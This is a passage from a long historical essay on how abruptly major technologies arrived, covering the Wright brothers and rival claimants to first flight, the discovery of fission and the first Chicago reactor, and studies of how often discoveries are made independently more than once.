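The longest distance grew almost 150-fold between December 1903 and October 1905, and then only sixfold over the next four years. The early growth came mostly from learning to control the machine. Wilbur's 852-foot flight ended when the Flyer pitched into the ground. In 1904 the brothers could fly in circles, but in tight turns the machine sometimes tipped over sideways despite anything the pilot did. They solved this problem only at the end of September 1905. A pilot who can circle a field safely can keep flying until the fuel runs out, which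 is how Wilbur's 24-mile flight ended. Turning was therefore a second threshold, and crossing it lengthened flights far more than any change to the engine or the wings. (AI Impacts counts the non-stop Atlantic flight of 1919 as a discontinuity, but in the speed of transatlantic travel, not in the distance flown.)

American Heritage's *A Machine of Practical Utility* (2025) describes the 1905 aeroplane as the last in a chain of seven experimental craft that began with the 1899 kite. Each one incorporated what the brothers had learned from the one before. The historian Peter Jakab also attributes their success mainly to their refinement of one basic design.

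### Did anyone fly before the Wrights?

Orville claimed that the 12-second flight was the first in which a machine carrying a man had raised itself by its own power, flown forward without losing speed and landed at a point as high as its start. This definition excludes short hops and the brothers' own attempt of 14 December. On that day Wilbur took off from a track on a hillside, climbed a few feet, stalled and came down near the foot of the hill after 3½ seconds.

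Clément Ader, a French engineer, has the best claim to an earlier take-off. In October 1890 his steam-powered *Éole* apparently rose a few inches and travelled about 50 metres, but he could not sustain or control the flight. He later claimed to have flown 300 metres in 1897 in a machine built for the French army, but the army's observers did not report a flight, and the Wrights called the machine a failure.

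Gustave Whitehead, a German immigrant in Connecticut, would have a stronger claim to have flown before the Wright brothers if the report of his flight were true. In August 1901 a local newspaper reported that he had flown half a mile under power and steered around some trees. No surviving photograph shows his machine in the air, and one of the two witnesses the newspaper named later denied being there. Whitehead never repeated the flight before reliable observers. The report is probably false, since someone who could make a controlled half-mile flight in 1901 would have had strong reason to repeat it.

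Richard Pearse, a New Zealand farmer, built an aeroplane with a home-made engine, and some neighbours later recalled seeing it leave the ground in 1903. But Pearse dated his serious attempts to 1904. He wrote that the machine swung sideways as soon as it rose and that he had never really flown it, and he credited the Wrights with the first successful flights.

Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew 722 feet before a large crowd on 12 November 1906. Many Brazilians regard him as the inventor of the aeroplane because he took off on wheels, while the Wrights needed a rail and, from 1904, a catapult. But in 1903 the Wrights had only the rail and a headwind, which shortened the take-off run but could not have kept their aeroplane moving forward against it for 59 seconds. Santos-Dumont's flight was powered and briefly sustained, but he had little control and could not turn back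 to his starting point.

Pima Air & Space Museum's *Wright 1903 Flyer* says the brothers were probably not the first to fly a powered aeroplane, but were the first to do it repeatedly with control about all three axes. That is reasonable if a hop like Ader's counts as flying. But control was still poor in December 1903, and on the first flight the aircraft darted up and down until it hit the sand. Under a stricter standard, such as flying a full circle, the Wrights would still be first, but the date of the invention would move to September 1904, when Wilbur first flew one.

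### How close did Langley come?

Langley tried to launch his full-sized Aerodrome on 7 October and 8 December 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Each time, a catapult on a houseboat threw the machine forward with Manly at the controls, and it fell into the Potomac. Langley blamed the launching gear. The Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* also states that the aeroplane caught on the launcher both times.

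The American aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss repaired the Aerodrome in 1914 and flew it off a lake at Hammondsport, New York. The Wrights were suing him for infringing their patent, so showing that someone else could have flown first would have helped him. In *Trials of the Langley Flying Machine at Hammondsport NY* (1921), Curtiss insisted that the machine had flown with its original motor, propellers and wing surfaces while carrying about 350 extra pounds. But his team had made more than 30 alterations, including stronger spars and new wing supports. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* adds that he replaced Langley's controls because they responded too slowly. Even then, the machine made only hops of about 150 feet until he fitted an 80-horsepower engine. When his crew removed one of the new supports in 1915, the rear wings folded up, as they had in 1903.

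These trials do not settle whether the original had enough power, because the old engine now gave only about 35 horsepower instead of 52. There is clearer evidence that the structure was too weak. In 2004 two engineers at the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel and found that the load at launch exceeded what the structure could bear. Langley's successful flight of a quarter-size model in August 1903 had not revealed this weakness. When every dimension of an aircraft is multiplied by four and the materials stay the same, the wing area rises 16-fold but the weight rises 64-fold.

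Langley therefore came close only on power, if at all. With a perfect launch and stronger wings, he might have won the credit for a short powered flight, but he would still have been far from a practical aeroplane. The Aerodrome had no effective way to correct a roll, and its pilot had no practice in gliding and could land only by coming down in the river.

### An open network and a secret machine

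The economist Peter Meyer compares early aeronautics to open-source software in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (2013). He describes how experimenters in many countries shared their results through clubs, journals, letters and visits, and treated hundreds of patents as publications instead of property. He thinks they cared more about solving the problem, and getting credit for helping, than about any business that might follow. Some, such as Santos-Dumont and the Australian Lawrence Hargrave, preferred not to patent their work.

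The Wrights benefited from this openness. Wilbur's request to the Smithsonian in 1899 brought him work by Lilienthal, Langley and others. Chanute visited their camp in three successive years and brought or sent other experimenters. The historian Tom Crouch, interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, says that Langley's models mattered to the brothers mainly as encouragement, because they showed that a scientist of his standing believed in human flight. Langley in turn heard how well the Wrights were doing from Augustus Herring, another glider builder, after Herring left Kitty Hawk in October 1902, according to a chronology from Monash University.

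After 1903 the brothers became secretive. They stopped flying in October 1905 and did not resume until May 1908. They said they stopped because too many people were coming to watch. American Heritage adds that they feared public flights would reveal too much to rivals before they had a patent and contracts to sell the machine. Many people doubted their claims until August 1908, when Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans, France.

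This secrecy delayed the effects of the jump in performance. *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025) collects information on about 14,000 patents. In its preliminary results, aeronautical patents in the four leading countries grew by 5 to 7 per cent a year until about 1906, much like patents in general, and then rose sharply. A wave of new aeroplane manufacturers followed in 1908. There is no visible response to the flights of 1903, which few people had seen or believed.

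Meyer calls the aeroplane a "macroinvention", the economic historian Joel Mokyr's term for a radical new idea without clear precedent. The term fits the aeroplane's effect on what people thought possible better than it fits its origins, since Meyer's own account describes decades of shared work before it.

The brothers enforced their patent against Curtiss and others. In Lemley's view this held back better aircraft, and the dispute ended only when the American government pressed aircraft companies to license their patents to one another during the First World War. The new industry abroad developed without the Wrights' permission. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* finds that manufacturers in several countries relied largely on public information.

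### How long would flight have waited?

European experimenters' flights give a rough estimate of the Wrights' lead, because none of these experimenters had seen a Wright aeroplane fly before August 1908. Santos-Dumont's 722-foot flight came almost three years after Wilbur's 852 feet. Farman flew Europe's first officially observed one-kilometre circle in January 1908, more than three years after Wilbur's first circle. Léon Delagrange stayed up for nearly half an hour in September 1908, about three years after the Wrights first did.

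Three years is probably too short an estimate for a world without the Wrights, because the Europeans had learned something from them. Chanute described the Wright gliders to an audience in Paris in 1903, and the French army officer Ferdinand Ferber built gliders modelled on them. netAirspace's *On This Day* records that Ferber was testing a glider with a 12-horsepower motor in May 1905. The Europeans also still had poor control of roll. Farman flew his circle as a flat, skidding turn using the rudder, and he didn't fit effective ailerons (hinged flaps that do the same job as wing warping) until the autumn of 1908.

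Somebody else would have found roll control eventually. The Englishman Matthew Boulton had patented a form of aileron in 1868, although experimenters took little notice of it, and the French engineer Robert Esnault-Pelterie tried similar surfaces on a glider in 1904. A delay of about five years seems plausible, and one of more than ten seems unlikely, because the First World War would have given governments a strong reason to pay for the work. Better engines would have got other people into the air even without roll control. Santos-Dumont's aeroplane had about 50 horsepower, four times as much as the Flyer, and could take off with much cruder wings and propellers, but the extra power would not have helped its pilot control a turn.

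## Which parts of nuclear fission's history were sudden?

The recognition of nuclear fission was sudden, and so was the change in a chain reaction's behaviour at the threshold where it becomes self-sustaining. Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, in December 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction four years later. Much of the work before each event was gradual, and several laboratories often got the same results within weeks of one another. Fission also releases millions of times more energy than burning the same weight of fuel.

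### Four years of unrecognised fission

James Chadwick identified the neutron, an uncharged particle in the nucleus, at Cambridge in 1932. Walther Bothe and Herbert Becker in Germany, and Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot in Paris, had already produced neutrons but had mistaken them for gamma rays. Neutrons gave physicists a new way to probe the nucleus, because its positive charge repels protons but not neutrons.

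In 1934 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi began bombarding one element after another with neutrons. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* traces his interest to Joliot and Curie's first production of artificial radioactivity a few months earlier. When Fermi's team in Rome reached uranium, element 92 and the heaviest then known, they found several new radioactive substances. They tested one against the elements from uranium down to lead, element 82, found no match and suggested that they had made element 93.

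On 22 October 1934, Fermi's group found that neutrons slowed by paraffin or water are much better at producing radioactivity, and they applied for a patent four days later. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008) describes the American version of the patent, which mentions the possible new elements but adds that the invention was "in no way dependent" on the theory being correct. This caution was wise, because most of the supposed new elements were fragments of split uranium.

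Ida Noddack, a German chemist, had objected in September 1934 that Fermi should have tested for every known element instead of stopping at lead. She suggested that the uranium nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. She was right, but nobody followed up the idea, and she did not test it herself. Physicists knew of no reaction that knocked more than a small fragment off a nucleus, and Noddack's reputation had suffered because other chemists could not confirm her claim to have discovered element 43. Her suggestion was only a precursor of the discovery, because she had no evidence that uranium split and no explanation of how it could.

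In Paris, Curie and Pavle Savić came close to discovering fission in 1937–38. They found a product of bombarded uranium that behaved chemically like lanthanum, element 57, but assumed it was a new heavy element. In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann doubted this result and began to check it. They thought they had made radium, element 88, which is chemically similar to barium, element 56. They added barium to carry the supposed radium out of solution, but then could not separate the two. In December 1938 they concluded that the substance was barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium.

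Hahn wrote about the result to Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who had worked on uranium with him until she fled Germany that July. She and her nephew, Otto Frisch, explained it over Christmas in Sweden. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid that a force like surface tension holds together, while the electrical repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. In uranium these effects almost cancel, so a single neutron can make the nucleus stretch and split. Meitner and Frisch calculated that the two halves would fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts of energy. Meitner also estimated that the pieces together would weigh about a fifth of a proton's mass less than the original nucleus. By Einstein's equation, *E* = *mc*², this equals nearly the same energy.

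Laboratories in Rome, Berlin and Paris had therefore been splitting uranium for years without knowing it. The evidence accumulated gradually, but physicists changed their minds within a few weeks. The four-year delay suggests the discovery could easily have come earlier. It would probably not have come much later, because Philip Abelson, a student at Berkeley, was already using X-rays to identify one of the supposed heavy elements. Soon after hearing the news from Berlin, he identified the element as tellurium, element 52.

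### The same results in several laboratories

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew about fission. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two more, those two could make other nuclei release four, and so on. He applied for a British patent in 1934. Esposito and Pisanti note that he hoped to use beryllium, which physicists wrongly believed to be unstable. Szilard had the right principle but no nucleus that would work, so his patent was a precursor of the reactor.

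The discovery of fission revived the idea. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news to the United States in January 1939, and physicists in several countries quickly confirmed it. They then asked whether a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of early reactor experiments, reports that a Paris team of Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski submitted evidence of these neutrons only eight days before Fermi and two colleagues at Columbia University in New York did. Szilard and Walter Zinn, also at Columbia, obtained the same result in a separate experiment.

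That summer, Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939) concluded in *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* that a chain reaction was possible if something slowed the neutrons without absorbing many of them. Their experiment, with about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide in a tank of liquid, was similar to one in Paris. They could not say whether water would work. George Thomson tried water and paraffin in London in the same months and concluded that neither would work.

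These are clear multiples, but their close timing is less surprising because the teams all started from the same published discovery. The French and German teams also made the same mistake. The French tested graphite in late 1939 and apparently decided that it absorbed too many neutrons, and Bothe reached the same conclusion in Germany in January 1941. He found that slow neutrons travel about 35 centimetres in graphite before it captures them. The correct value is about 50, and his graphite was probably impure. Because of his result, German physicists relied on heavy water, a scarce form of water with a heavier kind of hydrogen, and never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

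Independent teams also found that keeping the uranium and the material that slows neutrons in separate pieces worked better than mixing them. In January 1940 the Paris group put cubes of paraffin inside dry uranium oxide and found that the uranium captured fewer neutrons. By that spring Fermi and Szilard were planning the reverse, a lattice of uranium blocks inside the slowing material. Kurt Diebner, a German army physicist, arrived at the same arrangement in 1942. Reed finds this convergence unsurprising because everyone faced the same physics. The first Soviet reactor, which started in December 1946, was not independent, because its builders had obtained an American design through espionage.

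### Twenty-nine test piles

The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of fissions each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if *k* is exactly 1, and grows if *k* is above 1.

Natural uranium leaves little margin for losing neutrons. Only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form, or isotope, that splits easily. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which tends to capture fast neutrons without splitting. Slow neutrons are over 200 times more likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus than to be captured by a uranium-238 nucleus. Since there are about 140 nuclei of uranium-238 for each one of uranium-235, slow neutrons cause roughly 200/140, or 1.4, fissions for every capture. In January 1941 Fermi's group estimated that uranium produces about 1.7 neutrons for each one it absorbs, so they could lose at most about 40 per cent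 of the neutrons elsewhere and still keep a reaction going.

Fermi's team slowed the neutrons by stacking uranium and graphite bricks in a "pile", now called a reactor. The graphite acted as a moderator, slowing neutrons as they bounced off its carbon atoms without capturing many of them. Lumps of uranium worked better than a fine mixture because many neutrons could slow down in the graphite before they met uranium-238 again.

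Fermi also devised a way to test a large pile by building a small one. His team put a neutron source near the bottom and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. In a small pile most neutrons escape through the sides, and Fermi could calculate how fast the number would fall because of this leakage alone. If the measured number fell more slowly than that, *k* would exceed 1 in a pile so large that leakage did not matter. From 1941 to November 1942 his group planned or built 29 of these "exponential" piles, first in New York and then in Chicago. The table shows some of their results as Reed reports them. Each *k* is for a pile of unlimited size.

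| Pile | Date of report | Main change | *k* |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | March 1942 | Uranium oxide in iron cans | 0.87 |
| 2 | March–April 1942 | Dried, pressed oxide without cans | 0.918 |
| 9 | July 1942 | Very pure oxide | 1.004 |
| 10 | August 1942 | A different oxide, with less oxygen | 1.014 |
| 21 | October 1942 | Four layers containing uranium metal | 1.035 |
| 22 and 23 | November 1942 | Heavier lumps of metal | 1.039 |
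| 27 | November 1942 | Oxide only, with better graphite | 1.039 |

Esposito and Pisanti give 1.04 for the first *k* above 1, which they date to August. Reed's 1.004 is more likely, because the next pile reached 1.014 after an improvement of about 1 per cent. Reed's *k* of about 1.09 for pile 29, which combined oxide and metal, is so far above the other values that it may be a mistake.

The gains came from ordinary work on purity, moisture and materials. Neither the iron cans nor the impurities in the oxide had absorbed more than a few per cent of the neutrons, but removing several small losses raised *k* from 0.87 to above 1. Pile 11 had about twice the volume of pile 10 but almost the same *k*, 1.012, because the test corrected for leakage. All of these piles were too small to sustain a reaction because they lost too many neutrons through their surfaces.

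### Crossing 1

Workers began building Chicago Pile-1 (CP-1) under the stands of a university sports field on 16 November 1942. They laid about two layers per twelve-hour shift. The finished pile contained about 385 tons of graphite, 40 tons of uranium oxide and 6 tons of uranium metal. Wooden rods covered in cadmium, which strongly absorbs neutrons, kept the reaction from starting.

Fermi could see the threshold coming. Even below it, each stray neutron starts a short chain of fissions. If the chain begins with one fission, the total is

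1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

This is 10 fissions when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Fermi's team therefore counted more neutrons each time they took out the rods as the pile grew. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. The result would fall to about zero at the threshold. It was 390 at the 15th layer, 270 at the 25th and 149 at the 36th. By late November he could predict that the pile would reach the threshold at the 56th layer. Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, that the pile reached the threshold before the planned sphere was complete. The workers added one layer beyond the 56th and finished on the night of 1 December.

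The next day the team withdrew the last rod in steps. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, Fermi announced at 3:25 p.m. that the reaction was self-sustaining. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) gives *k* as 1.0006 for the whole pile, including leakage.

A rough calculation supports this figure. A pile of unlimited size made from the same oxide and graphite would have had a *k* of about 1.04, so CP-1 must have lost about 4 per cent of its neutrons by leakage at the threshold. Leakage is roughly inversely proportional to the square of a pile's size. The last layer made CP-1 about 1.8 per cent taller, and about 40 per cent of the leakage depended on the pile's height. The layer should therefore have raised *k* by about 2 × 0.018 × 0.4 × 0.04, or 0.0006. This estimate may be slightly too high, because the last layer contained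 no uranium.

Such small differences matter because they compound over many generations of a chain reaction. Suppose 1,000 nuclei split at once. If *k* is 0.999, only about 370 split 1,000 generations later, and after 10,000 generations the reaction has almost certainly stopped. If *k* is 1.001, only 0.2 per cent higher, about 2,700 nuclei split after 1,000 generations and about 22 million after 10,000.

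Most neutrons in a graphite pile cause another fission or disappear within about a thousandth of a second. With a *k* of 1.0006, a reaction doubles in about 1,155 generations (ln 2/0.0006). If every generation took a thousandth of a second, CP-1's output would have doubled every 1.2 seconds, much too fast to control by hand.

But about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come later, from the decay of fission fragments, after an average delay of about 13 seconds. These delayed neutrons raise the average time between generations to 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.086 seconds. The doubling time is then about 1,155 × 0.086, or 99 seconds. A more exact calculation, which treats neutrons with different delays separately, gives about 80 seconds. If *k* had exceeded 1 by more than about 0.0065, the reaction could have grown without the delayed neutrons and would have been far harder to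 control. CP-1's *k* exceeded 1 by less than a tenth of that amount.

The records of the experiment fit this slow doubling. The clicks of the neutron counter merged into a roar, and the team switched to a chart recorder, whose scale they had to change repeatedly. OSTI reports that Fermi stopped the pile after 28 minutes, while Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says it ran for 4½ minutes at about half a watt. Both can be right if the pile spent the first 23½ minutes reaching that power, which would allow about 17 doublings, or a more than 100,000-fold increase.

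The multiplication factor *k* rose gradually as the pile gained layers, but the pile's behavior changed abruptly at the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction. Well below the threshold, another layer only increased the neutron count, while at the threshold the same layer produced a reaction that would keep growing until something stopped it.

### From half a watt to useful power

CP-1 had no cooling or radiation shield, so its operators normally ran it at half a watt, less than a small torch bulb uses, and never took it above 200 watts. They rebuilt it outside Chicago in March 1943 with a concrete shield, and it ran briefly at up to 140 kilowatts. X-10, an air-cooled reactor in Tennessee, started that November and reached 4 megawatts in 1944 with better fans and fuel. The first full-sized reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, started in September 1944 but soon shut itself down because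 fission had produced xenon, which absorbs neutrons. The engineers added fuel and reached the planned 250 megawatts in February 1945.

Going from half a watt to 250 megawatts takes 29 doublings. At CP-1's rate of growth, that would have taken about 40 minutes, although the pile would have overheated long before then. Engineers took 26 months because they had to remove the heat, protect the workers and make fuel that could withstand the conditions inside a reactor.

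Even then, nobody used the heat, because the Hanford reactors were built to make plutonium, an element that forms after uranium-238 captures a neutron and that can fuel a bomb. In December 1951, nine years after CP-1, an experimental reactor in Idaho generated enough electricity to light four bulbs. A Soviet reactor at Obninsk began supplying a public grid in 1954. The first reactor was very weak, and reactors were slow to affect the energy supply.

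The energy in the nucleus did not depend on any of this engineering. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, about 50 million times as much as the roughly 4 released by burning a carbon atom. A uranium-235 atom weighs about 20 times as much as a carbon atom, so uranium-235 releases about 2.5 million times as much energy per kilogram as carbon. For natural uranium, the ratio is closer to 20,000 if only the uranium-235 splits.

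Physicists had known for decades that nuclei store vast amounts of energy. Esposito and Pisanti quote a 1946 review in which Fermi recalled that most physicists thought a large-scale release would need the discovery of some new phenomenon. Fission was that phenomenon, and it gave access to an energy source far denser than any chemical fuel, with no fuels of intermediate density. Gradual improvements to coal or explosives could not have led to it, and their rate of progress did not indicate how large the jump would be.

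### Why the bomb had no feeble first version

The American project progressed quickly partly because it grew so quickly. In March 1939 the US Navy contributed $1,500 to Fermi's research. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government had awarded research contracts worth about $300,000. By the end of the war it had spent nearly $2 billion, more than 6,000 times as much. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

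The German programme had no such increase. Reed judges that German physicists began with the same knowledge but had fallen behind in funding, staff and organisation by late 1942. Their last pile, in a cave at Haigerloch in early 1945, had only 1.5 tons of uranium. They estimated that the pile needed to be about 50 per cent larger to sustain a reaction. Italian engineers who modelled it in 2009 found a *k* of about 0.85.

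Most of the American money went to factories and reactors to produce material for bombs. Separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 is very difficult because the two are chemically identical and differ only slightly in mass. Plutonium was also scarce at first. The X-10 reactor produced a little over 320 grams in more than a year of operation.

New devices usually start out barely useful, like the Wrights' first Flyer, and improve through cheap trial and error. The bomb's designers could not work this way because their material was too scarce and expensive to spend on weak prototypes, and the government wanted a weapon it could use during the war. They relied instead on calculations and on tests of separate parts. They tested a complete bomb on 16 July 1945, and the United States destroyed much of Hiroshima with another bomb three weeks later.

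A feeble bomb was also physically unlikely. A chain reaction can't sustain itself in too little material, and once there is enough, even a very inefficient explosion is enormous. Uranium-235 holds about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, so if only 1 per cent of it splits, it still releases about 200,000 times as much energy as the same mass of TNT.

A large physical advantage does not always make the first version of a technology useful. The laser, first built in 1960, could produce far more concentrated light than any lamp, but early lasers had few practical uses. Building one was cheap, so researchers did not need the first one to be useful. If bomb material had been equally cheap and there had been no war, physicists might well have started with a device that produced a huge explosion but was a poor weapon because no aircraft could carry it. The first bombs were so powerful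 because of the energy in the nucleus, but they were practical weapons because material was scarce and the war was urgent.

How sudden the bomb seemed also depended on what people knew about the project. In December 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the work on early reactors, proposed to achieve a chain reaction by October 1942, start a pilot plant by October 1943 and produce useful amounts of plutonium by the end of 1944. Each step came within about two months of his target. A scientific committee he chaired had predicted in November 1941 that bombs could be ready in three or four years, and the first was used after three years and nine months. The committee's cost estimate of $80 million to $130 million was much less accurate.

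Few people outside the project knew about these forecasts. Smyth's account appeared only days after the bombing of Hiroshima and still omitted details of the first pile for security reasons. Fermi's technical report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), became public more than nine years after the experiment. The bomb surprised most of the world, but the scientists and officials in charge had been following a schedule for almost four years.

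## How often is the same thing discovered or invented more than once?

Newton and Leibniz independently devised calculus, as Bell and Gray did the telephone, and physicists in Paris and New York separately found that fission releases neutrons. But a few famous cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. Published estimates range from about one patent application in 5,000 to more than half of all major inventions. The range is wide mainly because researchers have studied different kinds of work and counted different things as duplicates.

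### Lists of known cases

The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled the best-known early list of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Their paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) lists 148. According to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and suggested that railways and electric motors had made the electric railway inevitable.

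Merton published a larger set in 1961. It had 179 discoveries with two independent discoverers, 51 with three, 17 with four, 6 with five, 8 with six, 1 with seven and 2 with nine. Some writers give the total as 264, which is the sum of these counts. Others give 261, which seems to leave out the three discoveries with seven or nine discoverers.

Neither list gives a rate, because the compilers looked for multiples and did not count the discoveries that only one person made. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* points out that lists of multiples are easy to find, but nobody seems to have listed the discoveries that no one else was close to making. The length of a list also depends on how long its compiler keeps looking. Ogburn and Thomas thought that further research could extend theirs considerably, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*.

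Some duplicate discoveries go unnoticed. In *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered*, Kolata (2006) describes researchers who published a rule for choosing among forecasts at random, then learned that others had found the same result at least 16 times since the 1950s. One of the researchers said none of the earlier discoverers had realised their work was not original.

### Rates among ordinary papers and patents

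To estimate how often discoveries are duplicated, researchers have to start with a whole population of discoveries and look for duplicates in it. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several such attempts in *How common is independent discovery?* The earliest he describes is Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Sixty-three per cent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that the scientists were on average halfway through their projects, which implies a risk of about 2.5 per cent of being beaten over a whole project.

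The career figure is compatible with this. A scientist who carries out 40 projects, each with a 2.5 per cent risk, has a 64 per cent chance of losing at least one race (1 − 0.975⁴⁰). But Hagstrom relied on scientists' own judgement of whether a rival's result was the same as theirs. Scientists who had abandoned a project after losing the race would also no longer have called it current.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a better record in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The scientists deposit each structure in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until publication. The deposits therefore show when a second team had done the work before it could read about the first team's result. Between 1999 and 2017, two or more teams independently worked out the structures of 2.9 per cent of proteins. This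 is the most reliable of the estimates for science, because it covers nearly all the structures in the field and includes teams that were beaten to publication.

Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that first appeared in evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6 per cent) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers must have shared an author, so Clancy thinks the rate of independent discovery was probably nearer 2 or 3 per cent.

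Michaël Bikard of the business school INSEAD used citations instead. He reasons that later authors who repeatedly cite the same two papers side by side are treating both as the source of one discovery. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million medical and biological papers. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* explains that he also scored each pair's similarity on measures such as wording and the months between publication, so that other researchers can choose how strict to be. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the papers in PubMed belong to one of his pairs. But both papers in a pair need at least five citations, and at least three papers that cite them together must be available in full. Many real duplicates could never qualify, so his method is better for finding multiples to study than for estimating how common they are.

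Patents give much lower figures. Until 2013, as in Bell's day, the United States gave patents to the first inventor. If two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the Patent Office opened a case called an interference to decide who had made it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected the 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from 1996 to 2012, which gives a rate of 0.02 per cent of applications. Some writers have wrongly quoted this as an annual rate. The figure leaves out inventors who gave up without applying because a rival had already succeeded.

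Clancy also estimates how often somebody reinvents a patented invention later. His calculation has two steps:

- Of 1.4 million American patents issued from 1999 to 2007, examiners used about 14 per cent as grounds for rejecting an application from the following decade as not new.
- Many rejected applicants only have to narrow their claims. In another large sample, examiners objected to 56 per cent of applications at some stage for lack of novelty, while 32 per cent ultimately failed for any reason. At most about 57 per cent (32/56) of the novelty objections were therefore fatal.

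Multiplying 14 per cent by 57 per cent gives 8 per cent a decade. Clancy puts little weight on this figure. It may be too high, because some later applicants had copied an earlier invention and changed it slightly, or too low, because other inventors found the earlier patent in the records and stopped.

### A sample of major inventions

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025), who writes about the history of technology, looked for three kinds of duplicate among about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. The loosest kind was an earlier description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For example, Julius Lilienfeld patented the idea of a transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs built one, but probably never made one. The second kind was a serious attempt on roughly the right lines, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's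 unsuccessful effort to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst. The strictest kind was a second success or near-success, such as the jet engines that Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle developed independently in the 1930s.

He found a duplicate of some kind for 105 inventions (55 per cent), and a second success or near-success for 72 (38 per cent). Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. Neither percentage changed clearly between 1800 and 1970, and rates were broadly similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

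Many of the classifications required judgement. Potter was unsure whether Gray's telephone was a serious attempt or only a description. He tried to exclude imitators, such as Thomas Hancock, who began work on his hardening process after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. But if historians described two efforts as independent, he usually accepted this without much checking.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

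| Sample | What counts as a duplicate | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| US patent applications, 1996–2012 | A contest over who invented first | 0.02% |
| Scientists' projects, 1966 | A rival got there first, according to the scientist | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | A second team did the work independently | 2.9% |
| US patents, 1999–2007 | A later application failed as not new | up to 8% a decade |
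| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | A second success or near-success | 38% |
| The same major inventions | Any plausible description, attempt or success | 55% |

Much of the gap between the protein structures and Potter's inventions probably comes from differences in importance, since important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein would bring from information available before the project began, and found that the most promising proteins had far more teams working on them. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

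Duplicates of famous inventions are also easier to find because people have searched harder for them. The Bell company's opponents had a great deal of money at stake when they looked for earlier telephones, and historians have kept looking since. Potter acknowledges that minor inventions are too poorly documented for a comparable study. Major inventions may therefore appear to be duplicated more often than minor ones partly because they are better researched and documented.

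The time allowed for a second discovery matters as well. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) models the problem for mathematical proofs. Once one mathematician has proved a theorem, a second proof counts as independent only if it comes before news of the first has spread. If the other mathematicians would together find a proof at an average rate of *λ* a year, and the news takes *u* years to reach them, the chance of an independent second proof is

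1 − e^(−*λu*).

Suppose that the others would find a proof about once in ten years, so *λ* is 0.1. If the news takes three months to reach them, the chance that they find a proof before they hear is 2.5 per cent. The chance rises to 10 per cent if the news takes a year and to 86 per cent if it takes twenty years. The difficulty of the theorem and the number of people working on it are the same in each case. A low rate of duplication in a field with fast communication is weak evidence that its discoveries depended on particular people, because most potential duplicators stop work when they hear the news.

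Communication can also create duplicates that are not fully independent. *The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) studied engineers from rival firms who met about every two months to set mobile phone standards. It compared the patents that followed 77 meetings with the attendance lists. Inventors who had attended the same meeting were up to about five times as likely to produce similar inventions. A count based only on patent similarity would include many such pairs.

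### A model based on chance

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that chance could explain the pattern in Merton's list. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples get one hand, some get several and some get none. The apples stand for ideas ready for discovery, and the hands for successful discoverers.

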